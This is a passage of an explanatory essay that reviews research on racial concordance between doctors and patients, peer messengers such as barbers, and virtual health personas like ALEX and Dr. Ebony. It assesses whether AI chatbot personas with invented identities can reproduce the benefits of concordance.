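There is better evidence on mortality among adults, who can decide whether to take a doctor's advice. *Racial Concordance and the Quality of Medical Care* (Frakes and Gruber, 2022) uses data from the US military health system. The system's doctors are also its patients, so its records include their race. When patients move between bases, the share of clinicians around them who are Black changes for reasons that probably have little to do with the patients' health. The change is not randomly assigned, but it is closer to random than a patient's choice of doctor.

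The researchers studied people with four chronic illnesses that can be fatal but are manageable with treatment. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of Black providers, which is a typical amount of variation, was associated with a 15% relative fall in deaths among Black patients with these illnesses, equivalent to 85 deaths instead of 100. They attribute between 55% and 69% of the fall to patients getting and taking their medication, and the rest to other aspects of the relationship with the provider.

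This is consistent with the Oakland study, since in both cases much of the benefit comes from something the patient agrees to do. It also suggests a modest use for chatbots, which can remind people to take their tablets whatever identity the persona has.

But the 15% describes what happens when more of the available providers are Black, not when a given patient sees a Black provider. Some of the benefit could come from white doctors learning from Black colleagues, for example. The study's earlier title used "concordance", but the final version is called *The Effect of Provider Diversity on Racial Health Disparities* (Frakes and Gruber, 2025), which better describes what they measured. Do No Harm, a group that opposes identity politics in medicine, has published a critique, according to The College Fix's *Anti-DEI medical group debunks study claiming black patients benefit from black doctors*.

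### What the reviews add

Reviews of the wider literature have mostly found mixed results. In 2009, Meghani and colleagues reviewed thirty observational studies covering four racial and ethnic groups and, according to Alsan and colleagues, judged the evidence inconclusive. An earlier national survey, *The promise and limits of racial/ethnic concordance in physician-patient interaction* (2006), also found limited effects overall but suggested that concordance matters more to some patients than to others.

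The most recent review is more favourable. In *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health*, Washington, Maitre and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 publications from 2015 onwards. They classed 22 as primary studies, and counted 17 of these as mainly favourable to concordance and five as mixed or dependent on context. Their counts by subject also include some reviews and commentaries. They counted favourable results in 11 of 14 publications on communication and trust, 8 of 9 on satisfaction and preference, 5 of 6 on the use and cost of care, and 6 of 8 on clinical outcomes.

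The count of 17 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it gives a survey of 19 dermatology patients the same weight as an analysis of 50,000 adults. Two of the 22 studies describe the racial make-up of the medical workforce and don't test how concordance affects patients. Most of the others are observational, so they are open to the kind of error that misled people about Florida. The list also leaves out the Oakland experiment, both analyses of newborn deaths and the military study, so it includes little of the strongest evidence on either side.

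Two earlier reviews disagree about communication. Shen and colleagues reviewed 40 articles and found that concordance was associated with better communication in several respects, though not all. Miller and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and found no consistent relationship in most analyses that adjusted for other differences between patients. Miller and colleagues' caution seems right for the observational studies. Overall, concordance seems to help some patients in some situations, most clearly when a wary patient has to agree to something unpleasant, but its average effect across ordinary medical visits appears small or uncertain.

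### Why concordance might work, and what software could copy

Better communication has the most direct support. In Oakland, men with a Black doctor were 10 percentage points more likely to bring up matters outside the screening, and the doctors' notes more often mentioned personal or unrelated health issues. These estimates are imprecise, but the notes on refusals show a similar difference. When non-Black doctors mentioned a patient's regular doctor, 60% of the mentions recorded an excuse, typically that the man would get the test from that doctor instead, compared with 14% for Black doctors.

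Alsan and colleagues also surveyed 1,490 Black and white men. The men chose a doctor of their own race about half the time when asked which doctor would be the most qualified, but nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of white men did so when asked who would best understand their concerns.

Software can explain what a cholesterol test involves, ask what worries the patient and let her change the subject, and the unnamed bot can do this as well as Denise can. But explanation probably doesn't account for all of the Black doctors' effect. If they had just explained things better, the gains should have been largest among the men with the least education, and the researchers found no strong evidence of that. They think the men gave less weight to the same information when it came from someone socially distant. If so, a bot that used a good doctor's words would reproduce only part of his effect.

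Another possibility is that clinicians who share a patient's identity are less biased. A review by Hall and colleagues, which Washington and colleagues include, found implicit racial bias among health professionals and links between that bias and how they dealt with patients. Bias doesn't seem to explain the Oakland results, though. The men who agreed to screening had similar test results under both groups of doctors, which suggests that the non-Black doctors were not withholding tests from men who needed them. These doctors had also given up their Saturdays to improve Black men's health, so they were probably less prejudiced than most.

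Where bias is the problem, patients benefit from a fairer clinician, and a clinician's race is only a rough guide to how fair they are. With software, the persona's race doesn't indicate fairness at all. If a model's responses treat Black women's pain as less serious, giving it a Black woman's photograph will not fix that. Its developer has to find the bias by testing how the model responds to different patients, and can then correct it in versions without a persona too.

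Shared experience is harder to copy. A Black doctor may know from experience how a hospital treats Black patients, and so may guess what a nervous patient is not saying. Washington and colleagues summarise a small interview study in which Moore and colleagues found that people preferred providers who shared their identity, partly because they expected to be understood.

Experience with similar patients seems to matter less than shared race. The Black doctors in Oakland saw more Black men in their ordinary practice, but this explained little of their success, and the non-Black doctors did not close the gap over successive Saturdays. Similarity in age or education between doctor and patient did not help significantly either, though the researchers had not assigned these at random.

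Training on many accounts of how hospitals treat Black patients can improve the questions a language model generates, but the model can't have been one of those patients. It may not always need to have been, because patients can feel close to a doctor for reasons other than background. Wiltshire and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Street and colleagues in which patients trusted doctors more when they felt they shared values and ways of communicating. Feeling that they shared a race or community made no such difference, and some patients felt unlike a doctor of their own race. A chatbot could match a patient's way of communicating without claiming an identity, but it is doubtful that it can share a patient's values.

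The remaining explanation is expected loyalty, a patient's belief that someone from their own community will not exploit or neglect them. It would explain why the Oakland effect was largest for services involving needles, where patients have more to fear, and why it was larger among men who mistrusted doctors. For invasive services, the effect was 14 points larger among men who said they would "not at all" trust a doctor to decide for them than among men who trusted doctors completely.

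The main problem with this explanation is that a man who expected loyalty from any Black doctor could have acted on that as soon as he saw the photograph, and the men didn't. Perhaps they were willing to give a Black doctor the benefit of the doubt but waited to hear how he spoke to them. In that case, both the face and the conversation would be necessary, and a chatbot with a suitable face and manner might be able to provide them.

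Shared identity could at least create an expectation of loyalty. But unlike Denise, a Black doctor in Oakland has a licence and a reputation that he could lose if he lets patients down.

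## What peer messengers achieve, and why

The Black doctors in Oakland resembled their patients but were also experts, so their success does not show how persuasive resemblance is without expertise. A peer messenger gives advice as a member of the audience's community, not chiefly as an expert. Examples include a barber who urges a customer to get his blood pressure checked and a cancer patient who tells others about screening. The version of Denise who talks about her tumour imitates the cancer patient.

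Real peers usually offer more than a similar appearance and voice. They may also have had the illness, live near the listener and be available the following week. A swap test can isolate the effect of resemblance, most simply by filming different people reading the same script.

### One script, four speakers

Loeb, Ravenell and colleagues (2023) did this for prostate cancer in *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos*. They wrote one script about screening and another about clinical trials, and filmed four men separately delivering each: a Black physician, a White physician, a Black patient and a White patient. They randomly assigned 2,904 American adults aged 40 and over to watch one of the eight videos, then asked how much they trusted the information. They counted trust as high if the viewer trusted all or most of it.

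Among the 1,703 Black viewers, 72.7% had high trust in a video with a Black presenter, compared with 64.3% for a White presenter. Among the 1,201 White viewers, the figures were 76.8% and 73.7%, not a significant difference. Both audiences trusted physicians more than patients (72.5% versus 64.6% among Black viewers, and 78.6% versus 72.0% among White viewers).

For Black viewers, then, a presenter gained about eight points by being Black and about eight by being a doctor. If the two effects combine in the way the researchers' statistical model assumes, they cancel out, and Black viewers would trust a Black patient about as much as a White doctor. (The odds ratios are 1.48 for a Black presenter and 0.69 for a patient, and their product is 1.02.)

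This is the closest any experiment with human speakers comes to changing the face of the clinic's bot while keeping its words. The result is more encouraging for Denise than the Oakland photographs were, perhaps because these viewers heard the man speak as well as saw him. But each role had only one presenter, and White viewers also slightly preferred the Black presenters, who may just have been better on camera. Allowing for that preference would reduce the eight points to about five. The odds ratios for the two audiences are also so close that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers measured only trust, immediately after the video, so nobody knows whether more men went for screening.

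### Messages about COVID-19

Two larger trials measured more than trust. For *Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, Alsan, Stanford and colleagues recruited more than 14,000 Black and Latino adults in May 2020. They showed them three short videos by physicians who either did or did not share the viewer's race or ethnicity. They then counted how many of seven facts about COVID-19 each viewer got wrong and how many of ten links to further information each viewer asked for.

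Black viewers asked for 3.57 links on average after hearing from Black doctors and 3.29 after hearing from other doctors. The doctor's race made no difference to what they learned, and matching had no significant effect on Latino viewers by either measure. Viewers did learn from the videos. People who answered the questions after watching made 0.46 mistakes on average, compared with 0.59 among those who answered before watching.

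Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*, ran a second trial that summer with 18,223 Black and White adults without college degrees. The researchers also measured how much viewers would pay for good masks and, a few days later, whether viewers said they were wearing masks and keeping their distance. The doctor's race had no significant effect on knowledge or on any of these behaviours for Black or White viewers. The estimates were not precise enough to rule out an effect as small as the one in the first trial, so the two results are compatible. Together, the trials suggest that matching the race of a doctor in a video does little to change what people do.

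The first trial also included a comparison unrelated to matching. Some viewers heard the social distancing script from Deborah Birx, the White House's pandemic response coordinator, and others heard it from one of the study's doctors. Black viewers rated Birx's video lower and watched less of it, but they knew just as much afterwards.

### Taking off the white coat

An experiment on flu vaccination shows a much wider gap between people's opinion of a speaker and their own behavior. Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, recruited 2,893 Black and White men aged 25 to 51 who had no college education and had not received that season's flu vaccine. Nearly half said they were completely unwilling to get vaccinated.

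The researchers hired five Black and five White actors to read a forty-second script about the vaccine. The same actors appeared as doctors in white coats and stethoscopes, and as laymen in white short-sleeved shirts. In some videos, White "doctors" added three sentences admitting that the medical community may have broken people's trust in the past. Each man in the study watched one video. The table shows the effects on Black viewers.

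| Comparison | Rating of speaker (standard deviations) | Rating of message (standard deviations) | Likelihood of flu vaccine (points) | Likelihood of COVID-19 vaccine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black layman instead of Black doctor | −0.54* | −0.08 | +1.9 | +8.8* |
| Black doctor instead of White doctor | +0.18* | +0.14* | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| White doctor with the admission instead of without | +0.10 | +0.14* | +2.7 | +5.4 |

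(Likelihoods are the viewers' own estimates on a scale from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.)

Viewers considered the layman much less qualified and trustworthy as a source of medical advice, yet they remembered more of what he said and became more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine. In a survey at least two weeks later, men who had watched a layman were also 15 percentage points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had had the flu vaccine. This last result is uncertain, because many men did not answer the second survey and pharmacies recorded fewer than 1% of the free vaccine coupons as used, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

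This makes the physicians' lead in the prostate cancer trial harder to interpret. Loeb and colleagues asked only about trust, and the men in the vaccine experiment would also have preferred the doctor on that question. A clinic that chose its persona by asking patients whom they trusted might well pick the less effective one.

Matching the doctor's race improved Black men's opinion of the doctor and the message, but did not significantly change their intention to get either vaccine. It had no effect on White men's opinions. But White men who got a Black speaker were slightly more likely to abandon the survey, so the study may have missed a small preference for speakers of their own race.

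When White doctors acknowledged past mistreatment, the message's rating rose by as much as it did when Black doctors replaced them. This supports the adaptation view, since a clinic can include an honest sentence about past mistreatment in any message, whether or not it shows a doctor. It is unclear whether such a sentence would help when it comes from software, because a bot had no part in the mistreatment and can't credibly apologise for it.

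The layman was most persuasive with men who had never had a flu vaccine. Their stated likelihood of getting one rose by 47%, and of getting a COVID-19 vaccine by 49%. Black doctors raised the intention to get a flu vaccine only among men who had recently had one. In Oakland, however, the most mistrustful men responded best to a Black doctor. Perhaps they needed to talk to him, which the men watching a video could not do.

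It is unclear why removing the white coat helped. Other Black participants judged the actors to be less educated in the plain shirt, so the layman may have seemed closer to the viewers in social class. People may also take in less from doctors because doctors make them nervous. Or viewers may suspect a doctor of serving insurers or drug companies. One participant complained of the "medical industry using mind games to get people to buy their nonsense". Only the first explanation depends on resemblance. The researchers compared laymen with doctors only for Black actors and Black viewers, so the results don't show whether a White layman would have done as well. Suspicion of a hidden interest would count against Denise, because she speaks for a clinic however she is dressed.

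### The barber and the pharmacist

The most impressive result with peer messengers comes from barbershops in Los Angeles County. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 Black men who were regular customers of 52 Black-owned shops. All had a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) of at least 140 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg).

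The researchers randomly assigned whole shops to two groups. In one, barbers encouraged customers to see a pharmacist, who came to the shop, prescribed drugs and monitored the results. In the other, barbers encouraged customers to live more healthily and see a doctor. After six months, average systolic blood pressure had fallen from 152.8 to 125.8 mm Hg in the shops with pharmacists and from 154.6 to 145.4 in the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the drop was 21.6 mm Hg larger in the pharmacist group. NHLBI, the US heart institute that helped pay for the trial, reports that the difference was still 20.8 mm Hg after a year.

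The 21.6 mm Hg difference measures what the pharmacists added, because barbers encouraged the men in both groups. Eric Muhammad, a barber and one of the trial's researchers, says that barbers have "a lot more influence than just the doctor walking in the door" in an Associated Press report by Marchione (2018), *Barbershop study trimmed black men's hair and blood pressure*, but this comparison doesn't test that influence. By the end, every man in the pharmacists' group was taking blood pressure medication, compared with 63% in the other group. Each had seen the pharmacist seven times on average and received $25 a visit towards his costs. Barbers were also supposed to measure blood pressure, but they did so in only 6 of the 28 shops, and the pharmacists took over. *Health promotion interventions for African Americans delivered in U.S. barbershops*, a systematic review, accordingly lists pharmacists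 as delivering the programme.

An earlier trial by Victor's team in Dallas shows more clearly what barbers can do without pharmacists. Barbers in nine shops measured customers' blood pressure and urged those with high readings to see a doctor, while eight other shops only handed out pamphlets. Blood pressure fell by just 2.5 mm Hg more among customers of the first nine shops, partly because the doctors they saw rarely prescribed stronger treatment. *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes*, a rapid review, reports that men with high readings improved significantly if their barber had referred them to a hypertension specialist, but not if he had referred them to a primary care physician. The two groups of men may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that a barber's encouragement would help little if the doctor doesn't improve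 the treatment.

The barbers may still have been essential. *Pharmacists delivering hypertension care services*, a review of 95 trials, puts the average reduction in blood pressure from a pharmacist's help at 5.3 mm Hg, a quarter of what the pharmacists achieved in Los Angeles. The barbers may not explain all of the difference, because these pharmacists also prescribed combinations of drugs, aimed for a low target and saved the men a trip. Measuring the barbers' contribution would take a trial that placed pharmacists in some shops with the barber's endorsement and in others without it. Most likely, the barbers persuaded wary men to meet the pharmacist, and the drugs then lowered their blood pressure.

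If so, the clinic's free places on Thursday matter more than who tells the patient about them. Every shop in the trial had a Black owner and every customer was Black, so the trial does not test whether shared race mattered.

### What peers offer besides resemblance

For *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants*, Kohrman, Rashid and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten of the barbers, twenty customers and one pharmacist. All came from the successful half of a well-known trial and were recalling it at least two years later, so their explanations do not prove what worked. They said little about resemblance itself. Nineteen of the twenty customers said convenience and comfort were major reasons for taking part. The barbers stressed how long they had been there. Nine of the ten had cut hair for more than twenty years, six of them in a single shop. One said that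 people in the community "already know who I am and what I'm about".

Shared race did not produce this kind of trust by itself. Olga Idriss Davis, an African American researcher who ran a similar project in Arizona, said in ASU Now's *Shave and a health check* (2016) that her race did not give her easy entry to the barbershops. A woman who treated the barbers like her own children asked, "Who is this chick on my turf". Davis had to earn trust over a long time, partly because earlier visitors would "smile at the door, gather data and leave".

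Some of what a peer offers is true testimony. One customer in Los Angeles told the interviewers that his barber had blood pressure problems too, and that they compared readings "like a competition". The pharmacists collected 83 stories from customers and posted them on the shop walls. An AI can pass on stories like these without pretending they are its own, provided real patients have told them and agreed to their use. The unnamed bot could quote a real survivor in the message where Denise invents one.

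Peers also stay around. In an interview reported by Cedars-Sinai, the hospital that ran the trial, the pharmacist Ciantel Blyler said she built rapport by being in the shop "day in and day out". Software can partly match this, since it can reply at three in the morning and retrieve last month's reading. It may be more reliable than a busy barber, but barbers can be very diligent. *Usual prevention in unusual settings*, a review of health programmes in shops and other businesses, describes an earlier Dallas study in which six barbers recorded 8,953 blood pressure checks during 11,066 haircuts. A bot's availability also differs from a barber's presence, because the barber can see that a customer looks ill or has stopped coming.

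Some local knowledge consists of facts that a developer can supply and keep up to date, such as which clinic is on the bus route or which pharmacy stocks the cheap version of a drug. Other local knowledge is harder to collect. A barber may know that a customer's brother had a stroke, or that the customer will agree to a test only if nobody presses him. Six of the ten barbers said they deliberately avoided being pushy. A system could learn such things about a patient only if she told it or if it gathered data that she might prefer to keep private.

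### A reputation to lose

The customers often worried about motives. In KFF Health News' *Black Men's Blood Pressure Is Cut Along With Their Hair*, Blyler says she had to convince them that the medication "wasn't an experiment" and that she was not making money from drug companies. A barber's endorsement helps with this worry because the barber has something to lose.

Suppose an adviser gains an amount *g* by giving bad advice, such as a payment for recommending a useless drug. If people find out, which happens with probability *p*, he loses an amount *L*. For someone who cares only about his own interests, the bad advice is worth giving only if

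*g* > *p* × *L*

For a barber, both *p* and *L* are large. The men in the trial had used the same shop for about ten years and came every two weeks, so a barber who lost one of them would lose about 26 haircuts a year, and more if the man told his friends. If the drug made a customer ill, the barber would hear about it at the next appointment. A customer can therefore trust his barber without thinking him unusually honest, as long as he believes the barber would be foolish to cheat him.

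Denise's *L* is zero. She has no income, friends or standing in the neighbourhood, and if her advice harms someone, the clinic can delete her and introduce a new character the next morning. The clinic and the developer have good reason to be careful, because they have reputations to lose and patients can complain, sue or go elsewhere. But the same is true with the unnamed bot. A face from the patient's community may raise the patient's estimate of what the speaker would lose by misleading her, without raising the actual loss.

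The persona could even make the system less accountable. If one model gives two patients the same bad advice through different personas, neither is likely to realise that it came from the same source, so *p* falls. Barbers can't hide the source of their advice in this way, because their customers know which shop they work in.

The actors in the vaccine videos had no reputation with their viewers either, and the laymen among them still persuaded people, so a messenger can be persuasive without being accountable, at least in a forty-second video. People may respond to a familiar sort of person because, in ordinary life, such people usually have to live with the consequences of their advice. An AI persona might therefore get the same response, though it would lack this accountability, which is one of the main reasons the response is normally sensible.

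A clinic that wants to provide this reason needs someone who can be held responsible. It could name a local nurse who reviews the bot's answers, takes complaints by phone and has the authority to switch it off. Patients could then judge her by what happened to their neighbours, as they do with a barber. Her name would work just as well on messages from the unnamed bot.

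## Whether the benefit carries over to artificial personas

A patient might respond to Denise as she would to a neighbour, even though Denise has no reputation to lose. Several teams have tested whether people respond this way to artificial doctors, cancer survivors and colleagues, most of which followed a fixed script.

### ALEX, a virtual clinician

ALEX (Agent Leveraging Empathy for eXams) is an animated clinician that a team at the University of Florida began testing on volunteers in 2017. It sits in a digital consulting room and explains screening for colorectal cancer, especially FIT, a stool test that patients do at home. It speaks with a recorded human voice, asks multiple-choice questions and adjusts its advice to the answers. The team made ALEX as a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman so that they could vary the clinician's apparent race and gender without changing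 the advice.

The early characters put people off for reasons that had little to do with race. *Development of a Credible Virtual Clinician Promoting Colorectal Cancer Screening via Telehealth* (Wilson-Howard, Vilaro and colleagues, 2021) reports on work with 25 Black men, one of whom thought the clinician looked like a mummy. *Key changes to improve social presence of a virtual health assistant* (Vilaro, Wilson-Howard and colleagues, 2021) describes parallel work with 53 Black women, in which the female version seemed to have fangs. The team redrew the mouth, added a white coat and used motion capture for more natural gestures. By the end, men called the character "brother-doctor", and some said they would rather talk to him than to their regular doctor. These were small groups of volunteers talking to a friendly moderator, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what patients would do at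 home.

Some of the women liked ALEX because she left race out of the conversation. One said "she didn't put no color in there, no age, none of that". ALEX appeared as a Black clinician, but they didn't feel that she was singling them out. Designers who match a persona's face to the patient's group may therefore do better not to mention the group in the text, at least for some patients. One of the men cared more about where the message came from, and would click on a link if it came from his doctors' hospital. The unnamed bot could also give him that reassurance.

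### What ALEX's race changed

Cooks, Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening*, tested racial matching with 2,267 Americans (840 Black and 1,427 White) aged 50 to 73 who were overdue for screening. Each participant saw a male or female clinician of their own race or the other race, presented either as an interactive animation or in still photographs with the same advice as text. Afterwards, 2,079 participants answered every question, including how strongly they agreed that they would talk to their clinician about the fecal immunochemical test (FIT).

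The main result was not statistically significant (b = 0.29, p = 0.10). The published 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.64 can't be right, because an interval entirely above zero implies a p-value below 0.05, and 0.29 should be at its midpoint. A lower limit of −0.05 would resolve both problems, so the paper is probably missing a minus sign.

It is also easy to misread the 0.29 as the benefit of matching for Black participants. Their benefit was only 0.12 (p = 0.46). On this scale, that means about 13% higher odds of giving a more favourable answer, with a margin of error that runs from 19% lower to 57% higher. White participants responded slightly worse to a clinician of their own race (−0.17, p = 0.18). The headline figure is the difference between the two groups:

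0.12 − (−0.17) = 0.29

A matched clinician is Black for a Black participant and White for a White one, so both numbers indicate a slight preference for the Black clinician. The calculation would still produce a positive number if matching made no difference and everyone found the Black characters slightly more appealing.

The effects on people's opinions were clearer. By the same kind of comparison, matching did more for Black participants than for White ones on the clinician's credibility (0.56, p = 0.01) and on how relevant the message seemed (0.47, p = 0.01). But these figures have the same ambiguity, and the attractiveness ratings suggest that the ambiguity matters. Both Black participants (0.59) and White participants (0.34) found the Black clinician more attractive than the White one. Cooks and colleagues think the voice or apparent age may explain the White participants' preference.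 The prostate cancer videos had a similar problem, since White viewers slightly preferred the Black presenters.

The researchers also tested whether these opinions could explain the effect on intentions. Adjusting separately for attractiveness, credibility and relevance reduced the effect from 0.29 to 0.07, 0.17 and 0.22, respectively. They conclude that a matched clinician may raise intentions by seeming more credible and making the message seem more relevant. That is possible, but participants gave all these ratings in one questionnaire after the session, and someone who had already decided to take the test might have rated the clinician more favorably. The large role of attractiveness also fits the simpler explanation that the Black characters were better made.

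An earlier report from the same project is more encouraging for a picture like Denise's. Krieger, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *A Pilot Study Examining the Efficacy of Delivering Colorectal Cancer Screening Messages*, studied 1,363 Black and White adults. According to a review by Raisa, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Virtual Health Assistants in Preventive Cancer Care Communication*, racial concordance made a difference only when ALEX was static. Perhaps people have more to judge in a clinician who moves and talks than in a photograph, which shows little beyond race, gender and age.

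Denise's photograph beside a text message is much more like the static ALEX than the animated one. But in Oakland a photograph of a real doctor had no effect until the men had met him, so the two findings support different conclusions. The 1,363 people met the same entry criteria as the larger group, and the two samples may overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. An effect that appears in only one version of an intervention can easily be due to chance.

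Animation had a more dependable effect than race. People of both races found the interactive clinician more credible than the static one (0.45) and its message more relevant (0.26). A clinic might therefore improve its chatbot more by making it converse better than by changing its face.

### From Sesi to Dr. Ebony

The ALEX experiments compared one persona with another. The University of Washington team behind Sesi, the breast cancer screening chatbot, later compared personas with a bot that had none, a comparison closer to the clinic's decision about Denise.

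Sesi got a poor reception when Marcotte and colleagues showed her to nine Black women in three focus groups. One participant objected to the Sotho name and said that other people "patronize us as if we know what it is to be in Africa". Another looked at the picture and wondered whether Sesi knew what she was talking about. The women were still open to seeing people like themselves. They liked an image of a Black woman working as a mammography technician, and one said that the people shown should be old enough to need a mammogram. In earlier interviews, 18 of 20 women thought a chatbot would be useful for scheduling, and women in the focus groups said they would use it if it was quicker than a phone call.

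For the next version, the team worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for Black women with breast cancer. Its founder, Bridgette Hempstead, chose the picture of a Black woman, and a participant in the earlier focus groups had suggested the name Ebony. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2022 test of Ebony. The team randomly assigned 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 to watch one of five short animations of a scripted chat. They wrote the script with community members and avoided language models, which might have given false or biased information.

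In four of these, Ebony was either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and she spoke either directly ("now", "you") or politely ("would you like to…?"). The fifth, a control, had no name or picture, didn't use "I", and presented facts about breast cancer in Black women. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they were to use it to book a mammogram. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

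| Version | Trust | Likelihood of using it |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

The five versions did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.29) or likelihood of use (p = 0.07). In narrower, planned comparisons with the control, women trusted the doctor about 0.2 points more (p = 0.04) and the survivor 0.14 points more, though the survivor result was not significant (p = 0.07). Likelihood of use was 0.23 higher for the doctor, which was also not significant (p = 0.09), and almost unchanged for the survivor (−0.02, p = 0.91).

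The data supported only one of the six predictions, the doctor's gain in trust. Even if all six were false, the chance of at least one significant result would be roughly one in four. The gain would also be small if it were real. In this study, a woman who trusted the chatbot one point more was 16 percentage points more likely to say that she was "very likely" to use it. A gain of 0.2 points would therefore raise that likelihood by about three percentage points, assuming that trust caused the intention to use it.

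Even that small gain may have nothing to do with race, because removing the persona also removed the warmth. Women rated the control as less polite than any version of Ebony, and one complained that it was cold and could have started with "Hi". A friendly bot without a face or a White doctor with the same script might have done as well as Dr. Ebony, but the experiment included neither. It tested the effect of having a persona, and finding out whether the persona's race matters would require a swap test.

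The team had expected the direct style to do better, because older Black adults in an earlier study had described direct chatbots as more factual. But women were slightly less willing to use the direct versions (p = 0.05). This result is hard to interpret, because they didn't perceive the direct versions as more direct, or the polite ones as significantly more polite.

### What women thought of Ebony

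The women's written comments are more informative than the averages. Many were glad to see a Black woman, and one wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features." A woman in the control group asked for a Black avatar. Other women felt stereotyped or targeted by the chatbot. One pointed out that not all Black women have natural hair and big hoop earrings.

Women objected to the name most often when it came with a medical title. In the two doctor groups, 11 women called it stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive, compared with five in the survivor groups. One thought "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan" would have been just as effective. Langevin and colleagues suspect that the name reduced trust in the doctor, in which case a doctor with a different name might have beaten the control more clearly. The name is easy to change, but the designers had no obvious way to foresee the problem,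 since both the name and the picture had come from Black women.

These comments suggest that the small average effect combines larger effects in both directions. Consistent with this, women who saw Ebony varied more in how much they trusted the chatbot, with standard deviations between 0.66 and 0.76 in the four persona groups, compared with 0.59 in the control group. Their ratings of how likely they were to use it did not show the same pattern. If some women gain trust and others lose it, a clinic would do better to let each woman choose than to give everyone the persona with the best average.

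The objection to the survivor was different. The script had Ebony say that a mammogram saved her life, which is almost exactly what Denise claims. One woman answered, "She is just a chatbot." Another said the claim made the chatbot feel "a little untrustworthy". So the false story may have undermined the trust it was supposed to create. A later section discusses whether such a story is deceptive.

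The woman who objected that Ebony was just a chatbot suggested that a real Ebony who had had breast cancer could introduce herself and explain that she was using a chatbot to pass on her message. This would take a volunteer and a few lines of text, and a clinic could easily compare it with the invented version.

### Preferences and benefits

In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) asked 317 Black adults aged 45 to 74 to choose an assistant to guide them through information on colorectal screening. The options were a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. Of the participants, 88% chose a Black assistant, with 58% choosing the woman and 30% the man.

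This supports matching much more strongly than any of the experiments do, but it only concerns people's preferences. The participants had to pick one of four faces, so the result shows which they liked best but not how much the choice mattered to them. A patient who slightly prefers a Black assistant counts the same as one who would refuse to listen to any other. The researchers recorded only these choices and did not test whether people who got their preferred assistant became more willing to be screened. They call for experiments that would.

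Other choices in the same study suggest that many people cared little about the assistant. About half (49.5%) wanted the information as text only. 280 people had picked a Black assistant, but only 160 people wanted an interactive assistant, so at least 120 picked a Black assistant and then chose to do without it. A human was more popular, with 64% choosing to have a short introductory video by a real doctor. The clinic could offer such an introduction with the unnamed bot too.

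Patients' preferences can also be a poor guide to what persuades them, as the flu vaccine videos showed. Maxim and colleagues found a milder example when they gave a White male assistant different voices. A faster, deeper synthetic voice made the information seem more accurate to Black listeners but did not make them more willing to be screened.

The choices show that software could often assign the wrong assistant even if it knew each person's race and gender. Among women, 84% chose the Black woman, but among men only 53% chose the Black man and 32% chose the Black woman. Automatically giving everyone an assistant of their own race and gender would have matched the choices of 218 of the 317 people (69%). A menu would have suited everyone without the clinic having to infer anyone's identity.

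In the first voice experiment, the researchers compared 37 synthetic male voices with a recording of an actor and picked the closest in pitch, speed and variation. Listeners who heard the synthetic voice were about as willing to be screened as those who heard the actor, and a second experiment with a Black female assistant had the same result. So a developer can give each patient a different voice without hiring an actor for every one. Neither experiment shows what the assistant's race contributed, because each used a single character throughout.

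### An agent that invents a shared past

A scripted persona can share a patient's race, but it is written without knowledge of her life. Oh and colleagues built an in-group persona agent from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, that starts from the user's own trouble and invents someone who has been through it, in five steps.

1. A "collector" chats with the user to find out what is worrying them. Its instructions tell it to ask about circumstances such as age, job and daily routine, and to give no advice.
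2. After every two turns, the model checks whether the chat has revealed at least three relevant facts about the user, such as their education, goals or feelings. If not, the collector asks more.
3. The model sorts what it has learned from what it has not. This keeps it from giving the character traits that the user never mentioned.
4. It writes five characters who share the user's worry but differ in details such as age or profession. Each has a background and a story about how they overcame a similar problem. The instructions ask for a story that feels "authentic".
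5. The user reads the backgrounds and picks a character. The system puts that character's description into the prompt, and the model plays the part for the rest of the conversation.

In the team's example, the user is a 27-year-old computer science graduate who feels behind his peers and is interested in AI research. The model invents a 26-year-old with the same degree who found it hard to break into AI research. This person replicated published experiments, blogged about them and contacted researchers, and one of those contacts eventually led to a junior post at a start-up.

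The story is a friendly gesture, but it also serves as evidence. The graduate comes to believe that someone got a job by writing to researchers, but the events in the story never happened. A neutral persona giving the same advice ("you could write to researchers whose work you like") would leave him to judge how likely it was to succeed. A real peer's success would give him some evidence of that, though weak, because it is only one case.

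To test the agent, the team recruited 210 Americans to talk about their careers and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group talked to the in-group character, another to the same model without a persona, and the third to a version that made brief remarks about its own feelings and preferences. The researchers then excluded people who had failed an attention check or gone off topic, which left 170. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

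| Statement or quality | No persona | Brief remarks about itself | In-group character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is very relevant to me | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| I feel a bond with the agent | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| I enjoyed the interaction | 4.70 | 4.76 | 5.54 |
| I felt comfortable | 5.41 | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Engagement | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |

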